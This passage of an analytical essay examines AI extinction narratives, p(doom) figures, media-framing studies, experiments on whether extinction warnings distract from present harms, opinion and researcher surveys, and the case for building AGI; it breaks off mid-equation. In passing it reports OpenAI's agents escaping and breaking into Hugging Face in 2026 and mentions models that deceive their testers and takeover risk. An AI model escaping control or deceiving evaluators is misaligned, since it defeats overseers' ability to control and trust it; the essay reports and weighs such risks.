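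Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk links the two futures. It covers extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically reduce what intelligent life could become, so the grander the future someone expects, the worse it is to lose it. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, objects that on this definition a fair and sustainable world without major technological progress would count as a catastrophe alongside nuclear war. This is a serious objection to the definition, but not to the fear of extinction, which people can share without wanting to colonise space.

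Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, drew on fieldwork among transhumanists, who want technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and among groups preoccupied with superintelligence. In a 2019 article, she reported finding both "existential hope and existential despair" in the same circles. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, count her among the few authors in their sample who examine the stories themselves. They quote her argument that expected advances in AI already "affect our conceptions of ourselves now", and that the effect depends on the stories experts and lay people tell. If so, predicting an AI apocalypse affects people even if it never happens.

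The doom version fits the scholars' definition less well than the hopeful one, because ancient apocalypses end well for the faithful and in the doom version everyone dies. Lindsay's word "eschatological", which refers to the end times in general, is more accurate here. The ancient writers also thought God had already fixed the outcome, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book because they think governments can still prevent the disaster. They are closer to Jonah, who warned Nineveh that it would be destroyed, after which the people repented and God spared them.

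### Does the likeness count against the forecasts?

Critics often use the religious comparison as if it settled the matter. Grba repeats the gibe that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks", a reference to the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. People on the other side do the same. Lindsay reports that the investor Peter Thiel warns of an antichrist who will use fear of catastrophe to set up a worldwide tyranny, and has named Yudkowsky as a candidate.

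But a forecast can resemble a prophecy and be right. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s because of overpopulation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Both warnings described a corrupt present, an approaching break and a few experts who saw it coming. Ehrlich was badly wrong, but Molina and Rowland were right, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases. Warnings about nuclear war and climate change follow the same pattern, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has shown a clock close to midnight since 1947. Anyone who rejects AI forecasts because they follow this pattern would have to reject these warnings too.

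Geraci makes a better argument. In 2010 he wrote that the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil influence public discussion "whether or not they are plausible". In *Engineering Prophecies*, he goes further and treats their likeness to religious prophecy as a reason for doubt, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. This argument depends on which track record one chooses. Religious prophecies of the end have always failed, while computer scientists' predictions about computers have a mixed record. Any record of predictions of human extinction will also show only failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

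Geraci concedes that charts of measurable progress are "at least more promising" than a vision in the night. He also objects that exponential growth can't last and that extrapolation misses surprises. These objections are sensible, but they don't depend on any likeness to religious apocalypse. He was writing in about 2018, and his example of current AI was software that suggested short replies to emails. The later success of language models was a surprise in the opposite direction from the kind he meant, though mind uploading has still not been achieved.

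Lindsay's most ambitious argument is that talk of AGI is self-contradictory. In a book on AI by Henry Kissinger and three co-authors, he finds claims that AI will bring order and chaos, ignorance and certainty, and he points out that in logic anything follows from a contradiction. Some of those passages are hard to reconcile. But it isn't contradictory to think that AI might bring either order or chaos, since these are alternative possibilities.

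If people find a doomsday scenario convincing partly because they grew up with similar stories, their certainty is weaker evidence that it is true. The same is true of people who expect paradise. This does not weaken arguments such as instrumental convergence, because anyone can check those without trusting the person who makes them.

### How people present the danger

Anyone who warns of human extinction has to make an event that has never happened seem close and serious. A dated scenario such as *AI 2027* does this with months, company names and numbers of machines. The detail helps readers picture the danger and gives critics something to check, but it also makes the exact story less likely. Lindsay complains of an "illusion of precision". Bareis and colleagues similarly complain that stories of a sudden breakthrough give people the sense that there is little time to act, but seldom include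 signs to watch for. *AI 2027* does better on signs, because its authors named measurable steps along the way and later graded some of them.

People also express the risk as a single probability, "p(doom)", instead of describing a scenario. The term began on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, where the programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first in a 2009 comment. It became widely known in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. Published figures range from zero (Marc Andreessen) to at least 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

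People who estimate the chance of "doom" aren't all answering the same question. The word can mean that everyone dies, that machines take control, or that something else ruins humanity's future. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20 percent. But he put the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at roughly 50 percent. Some estimates cover this century, others have no end date, and some apply only if somebody builds superintelligence. A researcher who thinks superintelligence has an even chance of arriving this century, and a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, could give 10 percent as the overall risk this century or 20 percent as the risk if it arrives.

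Hinton's own estimate of the risk is above 50 percent, but he lowers it to between 10 and 20 percent after allowing for the views of others. In a 2023 survey, many AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a hundred years. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority who gave much higher figures pulled the average up to 14.4 percent. A journalist could accurately report either number, but the choice would greatly change readers' impression of the risk.

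Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers have an "aura of perceived objectivity" and make whoever offers them look like an expert on the future. If someone claims that a measure would reduce the danger by a certain percentage, not taking that measure also starts to seem irresponsible. This criticism is fair for a bare p(doom), but less so for Carlsmith's calculation, because he published each step and readers can replace his numbers with their own. Without numbers, though, two people who both call extinction "a serious possibility" might mean 1 percent and 50 percent, and would not discover that they disagree.

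The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already spend money to prevent. The comparison spread quickly, and Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September. The comparison is about priority, but it is easy to misread as a claim about evidence. Pandemics have killed many millions of people and atomic bombs have destroyed two cities, while the case that AI could cause extinction still rests mostly on argument and on much smaller failures. The comparison also suggests remedies that may not work for AI, since inspectors can count warheads and weigh uranium, but a thief can copy a model.

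An open letter also draws on the reputations of its signatories. The two letters of 2023 relied heavily on scientists and company heads. The Future of Life Institute sought a much wider range of signatories for its Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, the British businessman Richard Branson and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Altman and Amodei did not sign.

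The wording helps to explain how such people could agree. The statement begins with the health and prosperity that AI tools might bring, then lists people's economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom, dignity and control, threats to national security and, last, human extinction. Someone who cares only about jobs or civil liberties can accept that list, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer fears extinction. It is better evidence that the signer wants a ban, which the statement calls for. The long and varied list of names also changes the apocalyptic story a little, because the warning no longer comes from a few people with special insight.

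In 2026 the word "superintelligence" entered official use in the United States. Axios reported that the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on 25 September, which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement. Four days later Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and in October, according to Gizmodo, he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Bostrom had made the word famous in a book about losing control of a superintelligent machine, and the signers of October 2025 used it for something they wanted to ban. Trump used it while promising never to "stifle" AI. Official titles like these make superintelligence sound real and near, which helps both those who want to stop it and those who want to build it first.

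### How much of the news is about extinction?

Morozov wrote in 2023 that discussions of AGI were full of apocalyptic scenarios. Researchers have also studied the much larger body of news about AI in general. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals, and identifies whether to slow AI development down or speed it up as one of the central disputes. It studies "frames" in the sociological sense, meaning the schemas through which people interpret an issue. Linguists use "frame" more narrowly, for the type of situation a particular word calls to mind. "Warn", for instance, calls to mind a speaker, a message and a topic.

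In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) used the linguists' frames to study 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India, and covered the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT. A program labelled the frames in every sentence that mentioned AI, and the researchers chose the ones connected with danger, crime, weapons and deception. The share of articles with at least one such frame rose from 37.7 percent before the launch to 44.8 percent after it.

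Part of that rise may have come from a one-third increase in mentions of AI per article, which gave articles more chances to include a danger frame. The share of danger frames among all frames avoids this problem, and it still rose by about a quarter, from 1.76 to 2.19 percent. Readers probably noticed the growth in volume more. The number of articles per month grew from 132 to 842, so the number with a danger frame rose from about 50 to about 377.

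A story about AI preventing harm can also use a danger frame, so Ryazanov and colleagues had two people read 400 of the sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other found 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to 28 percent by one reader's count and 30.5 percent by the other's. That group probably includes some warnings of extinction, but the researchers give no separate figure for them. Their sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety released its statement.

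For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the harms in each article, and it found at least one harm in 16,312 of them. The researchers developed categories by hand from a sample of 1,060 harms, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

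| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual abuse images | 8.29% |
| Existential | 7.24% |
| Environmental | 1.86% |

One article can count in several rows. The existential share comes to about 1,180 articles, or fewer than 3 in 100 of all the AI articles collected. The category also covers more than extinction, because it includes a loss of control that leads to war. But GPT-4o may have missed some cases, since the researchers kept any category in which it found at least 70 percent of what the human coders did. If it missed three in ten articles here, the true share would be nearer 10 percent. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more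 often than left-leaning ones, 9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent.

By this count, fear of extinction had not crowded everyday harms out of the news by late 2024. But Allaham and colleagues count a front-page warning and a passing remark equally. The articles they studied were also published before *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the escapes of OpenAI's agents in 2026, so extinction's share of the coverage may well be higher now.

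Coverage also differs by region. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, October 2026) examined 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The study used two language models to identify the moral of each story, then sorted the morals into types such as caution and innovation. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than articles from the other regions. Caution here includes ethics, regulation and every sort of harm, so the result cannot separate fear of extinction from worry about biased software.

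Most of the gap seems to come from the general tone of North American news. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same tone, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. That adjustment may remove too much, since a story warning about AI is negative partly because of the warning. Their other comparison avoids this problem by comparing articles about AI with 4,000 that their search had caught but that were not mainly about AI. In North America, the estimated chance of an article being negative was 33.1 percent for those about AI and 40.8 percent for the rest. In the other regions, neither figure rose above 25 percent.

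## Do the warnings change what people believe?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay written in reply. The editors assumed that people's concern is limited, so those who fear extinction will care less about biased software, deepfakes and lost jobs. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had raised a similar worry in *Nature* in 2016.

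The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms can be about individuals or institutions. Reading the warnings might make a person care less about those harms. The warnings might also lead parliaments, newspapers and research funders to neglect those harms, even if the average reader cares about them as much as before. The effect on individual readers is much easier to test.

### The headline experiments

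*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

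In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so the groups' texts would differ in content but not style.

Participants then rated the existential risks, immediate risks and benefits of AI. In Study 1 they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In Study 3 they asked all three questions. These are the effects of reading the extinction headlines:

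| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
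| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

P is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they were testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and some would look true by chance. By convention, researchers take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

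The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 is 7 percent of the range of a five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harms also rose, though only one of those rises was statistically significant. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

The exception is a 0.42-point fall in how seriously people in Study 2 rated the impact of immediate harms. It just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it is what the *Nature* editors would have predicted. Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question in Study 3 and found no fall. Their figures imply a 95 percent range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible. When they sum up their results, they claim only that they found no "consistent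 evidence" of distraction. That is more accurate than the article's title, or its introduction and discussion, where they deny any distraction outright.

In Study 3, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising because one of the two is human extinction. Perhaps they did not take the extinction item literally, or perhaps ten-point scales are a poor way to compare harms as different as job loss and extinction.

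The experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines in a single sitting, so they can't show how long the effect lasts or what months of such headlines would do. Participants could also give both kinds of harm a nine, whereas someone with one vote or one hundred dollars to donate has to decide which to prioritize.

### Legislators and newsrooms

*Nature*'s editors were also worried about governments, and a survey of readers cannot settle that part of their claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts the Zurich result as evidence against the claim that the warnings distract individuals. But it leaves open how they affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make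 documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe and noted that there were no early-warning indicators for one.

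Officials paid attention to existential risk in 2023. It came up in the White House and Downing Street, and the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. It is much harder to know what these officials would have done without the warnings. They might have spent the time on biased software or on something other than AI.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes a version of the distraction argument in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the interest and investment, and these increased concern about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did attract investment, the argument would still need evidence that the investment made governments neglect present harms. The paper accepts that technology executives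 who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could well have that effect, but their resistance need not be connected to talk of extinction.

Newsrooms are easier to study than cabinets, and article counts by Allaham and colleagues give little support to the idea that the warnings distract newsrooms. A comparable test for legislators would track hearings, bills and research budgets over several years. It would also have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which was released only months before them.

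### Concern and action

People can become more worried about extinction and still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns built on extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect the end of humanity with their own lives. It also says that concern rises more when a message is about job loss or damage to relationships or mental health, and reports that message tests with 1,063 respondents support this.

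Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation and one of his co-authors works for Blue State, a campaigning agency, so they were looking for effective messages. That gives them a reason to want the right answer, though they may also like an answer that calls for new campaigns. If they are right, present harms attract people's attention more easily than extinction does, contrary to the distraction argument. Their paper predates the summer and autumn of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and AI researchers began to warn the public in their own names.

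### What the public fears

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022. It rose to 52 percent by August 2023 and was 50 percent in June 2025.

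Almost all of the rise therefore came in eight months that included both open letters. Those were also the first months in which millions of people used ChatGPT or heard that it might replace them at work, so the series can't show how much the letters contributed. The question also doesn't mention extinction.

Pollsters who do ask about extinction find that many people think it likely. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. Fifty-three percent said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent said the same of AI becoming so advanced that humans could no longer control it. In the same survey, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

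The warnings became much louder the following September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Later that month, Politico published a poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). YouGov had already found such a majority eleven months earlier, so Coxon and Hubinger can't have created it, though they may have enlarged it.

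These polls are hard to compare because their wording differs. Someone who thinks AI "could" destroy humanity may put the chance at 1 percent, far from "likely". Advocacy groups also commission polls. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a 2024 survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers. More than half of Americans in the survey were "concerned" about them, but people can be concerned about something they consider very unlikely.

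Most polls on AI ask about nearer things:

- In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March 2026, 57 percent said AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34 percent said the opposite. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reported that worry about jobs seemed to be a major reason.
- In April, 63 percent of voters told Fox News that AI hurts privacy and 56 percent that it hurts job creation, as Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported. On their own lives they were almost evenly divided, with 30 percent saying it hurts and 26 percent that it helps.
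- Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* covers a November 2025 poll in which 58 percent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over five years. Only about three in ten employed voters were very or extremely concerned about their own jobs.

In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 elections, two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, were a major factor for over half of voters. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one in their community. Voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were opposed, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. In earlier CBS polling, people objected largely over the environment and the use of resources.

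These answers are poor evidence that voters fear extinction. Voters can give the same answer about harm to society whether they expect a data centre to raise their electricity bill or a machine to kill everyone. CBS News (2026) reported in its overview of the exit poll that people in both parties were worried about affording petrol, groceries and utilities, and that they most often chose the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy.

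Most Americans say AI may well destroy humanity, but few seem to vote as if they expect it. Perhaps they think a single vote would make no difference, or perhaps "somewhat likely" is an easy answer to give a pollster. The polls don't show which explanation is right.

### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

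The survey asked some respondents what probability they put on future advances in AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It asked others about the same outcome either caused by human inability to control future AI systems or occurring within the next hundred years. AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to all three questions and found that 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The average estimate was 18.2 percent.

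On the general question, the median rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024. A small shift in opinion could have caused this, because researchers tend to answer in round numbers. If the share answering 10 percent or more rises from 49 to 51 percent, the median can jump from 5 to 10. The average rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers already gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the question (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

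The warnings of spring 2023 don't seem to have created this concern among researchers. In AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer to every question of this kind was at least 5 percent. For the general question, it was 5 percent both before the two open letters and in October 2023. It rose only later, when researchers had also seen another year of better models.

#### Objections to the survey

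Ten percent of those invited responded, and worried people may have been more likely to do so. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with figures from 2023, when 15 percent responded. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys suggesting that about 10 percent is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents about $50 each so that people with no special interest would also take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

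Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so activists can't have produced that figure. The true median could still be lower, because some people refuse such surveys when they think the subject is silly, but Grace thinks there are few of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less.

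Some critics suspect that people who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent mean something tiny. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues that Grace mentions, people read examples such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning before answering in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that somebody who means 0.0001 percent would round it to 0 or 1, not 5, and that many respondents gave 10 percent or even 50. She adds that she knows of only one such result. Her reply is reasonable for AI researchers, who use probabilities at work, but an effect that large deserves another test on them.

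Small differences in wording also affect the answers. In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent for the general question and 10 percent for the variant about loss of control. Both can't be accurate, since loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine. The forecasts of AI progress in the 2024 survey are even more inconsistent. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the same chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2098.

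Grace accepts that such forecasts are unreliable, but she thinks the survey is useful because it disproves the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried. The survey does show that some people in the field are worried, but that is a much weaker claim than a 10 percent chance of doom.

She also concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low. *Scientific American*'s *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to coverage of the 2023 survey, describing a run of headlines about a 5 percent chance that AI could "wipe out humanity". Respondents could also count a future in which people survive but are powerless toward their estimates.

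#### What researchers worry about most

A researcher can put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent and still worry more about something else. In the 2024 survey, 83 percent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Faster progress than at present was preferred by 34 percent and slower progress by another 34 percent, although 72 percent wanted more research on safety. *Portfolio* mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question.

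Newer surveys use other definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that, if nothing changed, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The study counted either a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or higher. The researchers most often named malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years. A sample that small gives only a rough idea of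 what the field thinks.

Published estimates of the risk may now also be reaching people through chatbots. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question. Their median answer was 10 percent. Nine in ten answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers who answered the same question in 2023. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including the expert surveys, since 18 percent of their explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasters. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk will therefore probably get a figure near 10 percent, with little sign of how widely researchers disagree.

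## What is the argument for building AGI if it might be catastrophic?

Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction and run companies trying to build AGI. Safety-minded builders like them give four main reasons: the benefits would be enormous, somebody will build AGI anyway, people learn to make AI safe by building it, and more people will die if it is delayed. Someone can accept one of these reasons and reject the others. For example, a researcher who wishes nobody would ever build AGI might still join a careful laboratory because she expects a careless one to build it first.

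### The benefits

In his 2023 plan, Altman imagines everyone having help with almost any mental task. Amodei (2024) is more detailed in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he says powerful AI could fit a century of scientific and social progress into the five to ten years after its development. He thinks it could cure most diseases, treat mental illness, speed up growth in poor countries and possibly double the human lifespan. He is more guarded about politics. He thinks spreading the gains fairly would take deliberate effort, and he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself.

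Amodei says people sometimes think he is a "doomer" because he talks so much about danger, but that he focuses on the risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a good future.

Even if all of this is right, it is a reason to build AGI at some point, not necessarily this decade. If a cure for cancer would be just as welcome in 2060, a cautious person could wait for better safety methods. The benefits are a reason to hurry only if waiting is itself harmful. The argument also depends on AGI being necessary for these benefits, but more limited systems might provide many of them.

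### Somebody will build it anyway

Anthropic's founders started the company because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution but "aren't confident it will go well", according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic calls its decision to build AI despite that worry "a calculated bet", in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes with scorn. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

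Whether the bet is a good one depends on how a careful company's entry changes the overall risk. Suppose a careless company would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one a 10 percent chance. If the careful company enters and has an even chance of building AGI first, the overall risk falls from 20 to 15 percent. But an extra competitor may also make everyone hurry. If that raises each company's risk by half, to 30 and 15 percent, the overall risk becomes 22.5 percent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

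In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's core views, Matuschak complains that Anthropic discusses neither side of this calculation. He asks why its founders, funders and employees would resist the strong incentives they all have to speed up, and whether other laboratories would pay any attention to the safety work it publishes.

Getting there first may not be enough either. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, considers how an AGI race could end in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his book-length essay against AGI. He sees four possibilities:

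- Governments stop the race, by agreement or by force.
- One side develops AGI and uses its advantage to stop everybody else.
- The rivals destroy one another's ability to continue.
- Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

A careful winner would therefore have to stop its competitors, or they would soon have AGI too. Aguirre expects nuclear-armed governments to see this as a threat to their existence and attack before it happens.

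In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), Bostrom proposes making the race less hostile by letting people and governments worldwide, including strategic rivals, buy shares in the companies that build AGI. China would then profit from an American success and have less reason to race or to sabotage it. But investors depend on the host government to respect their property, and they would have most reason to doubt that it will during a crisis. Bostrom suggests making seizure harder through legal protections and data centres spread across several countries, but it's difficult to imagine either the American or Chinese government relying on those for its security.

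The claim that AGI is inevitable is also incomplete without an estimate of when it will be built. Aguirre points out that governments have put limits on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. Even if such limits eventually fail, they can delay a technology by decades, which would be valuable if researchers used the time well.

### Learning by building

Altman's plan says safety and capability are "correlated in many ways" and attributes OpenAI's best safety work to its most capable models. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, also says the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. For example, engineers can't study how a model deceives its testers until a model is capable enough to do it.

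OpenAI adds that the public should use each model as it arrives. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it explains that it used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, after a series of systems that could solve only toy problems. It therefore thought it sensible to practise extreme caution on weak models, and in 2019 it at first withheld its text generator GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which people learn how to make the next one safe by using the present one. On this view, releasing models helps safety and gives society time to adapt. OpenAI observes that experts judged the release of ChatGPT according to which of these two views they already held.

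Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people get only one try is a direct objection to this. Soares accepts that safety research and capability research are connected, but he thinks researchers could spend many years studying the models they already have. His reply is strong because needing capable models to study doesn't by itself justify building more capable ones every few months. If researchers take two years to understand each generation, they will learn its lessons too late to apply them to the next.

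OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and that nobody has yet proved that greater intelligence can help people align a superintelligence. In the 2023 plan, Altman also wrote that safety had to progress faster relative to capability, and that AGI projects would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. Learning by building works best while people can survive the mistakes, so it offers much less reassurance about the last steps, where they might not.

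### The cost of waiting

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a civilisation spread through space could support an immense number of happy lives, so every year of delay in getting there loses some of them. He concluded, however, that avoiding extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

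Most of the lives in that calculation belong to people who don't exist yet. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people alive now, and waiting then looks far more harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore argues that humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to risk an operation than like someone playing Russian roulette, the common comparison.

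#### A worked illustration

A short calculation shows what this implies. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Bostrom's daily figure comes to about 62 million deaths a year, or between 0.7 and 0.8 percent of the world's people. Take 0.73 percent, and suppose that AGI would end nearly all deaths unless it caused a catastrophe that killed everyone. Let p0 be the chance of catastrophe if companies build AGI now, and p1 the chance if they wait a year and use the time to make it safer. A year's delay then saves more of the people now alive if

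(1 − p1)(1 − 0.0073) > (1 − p0)

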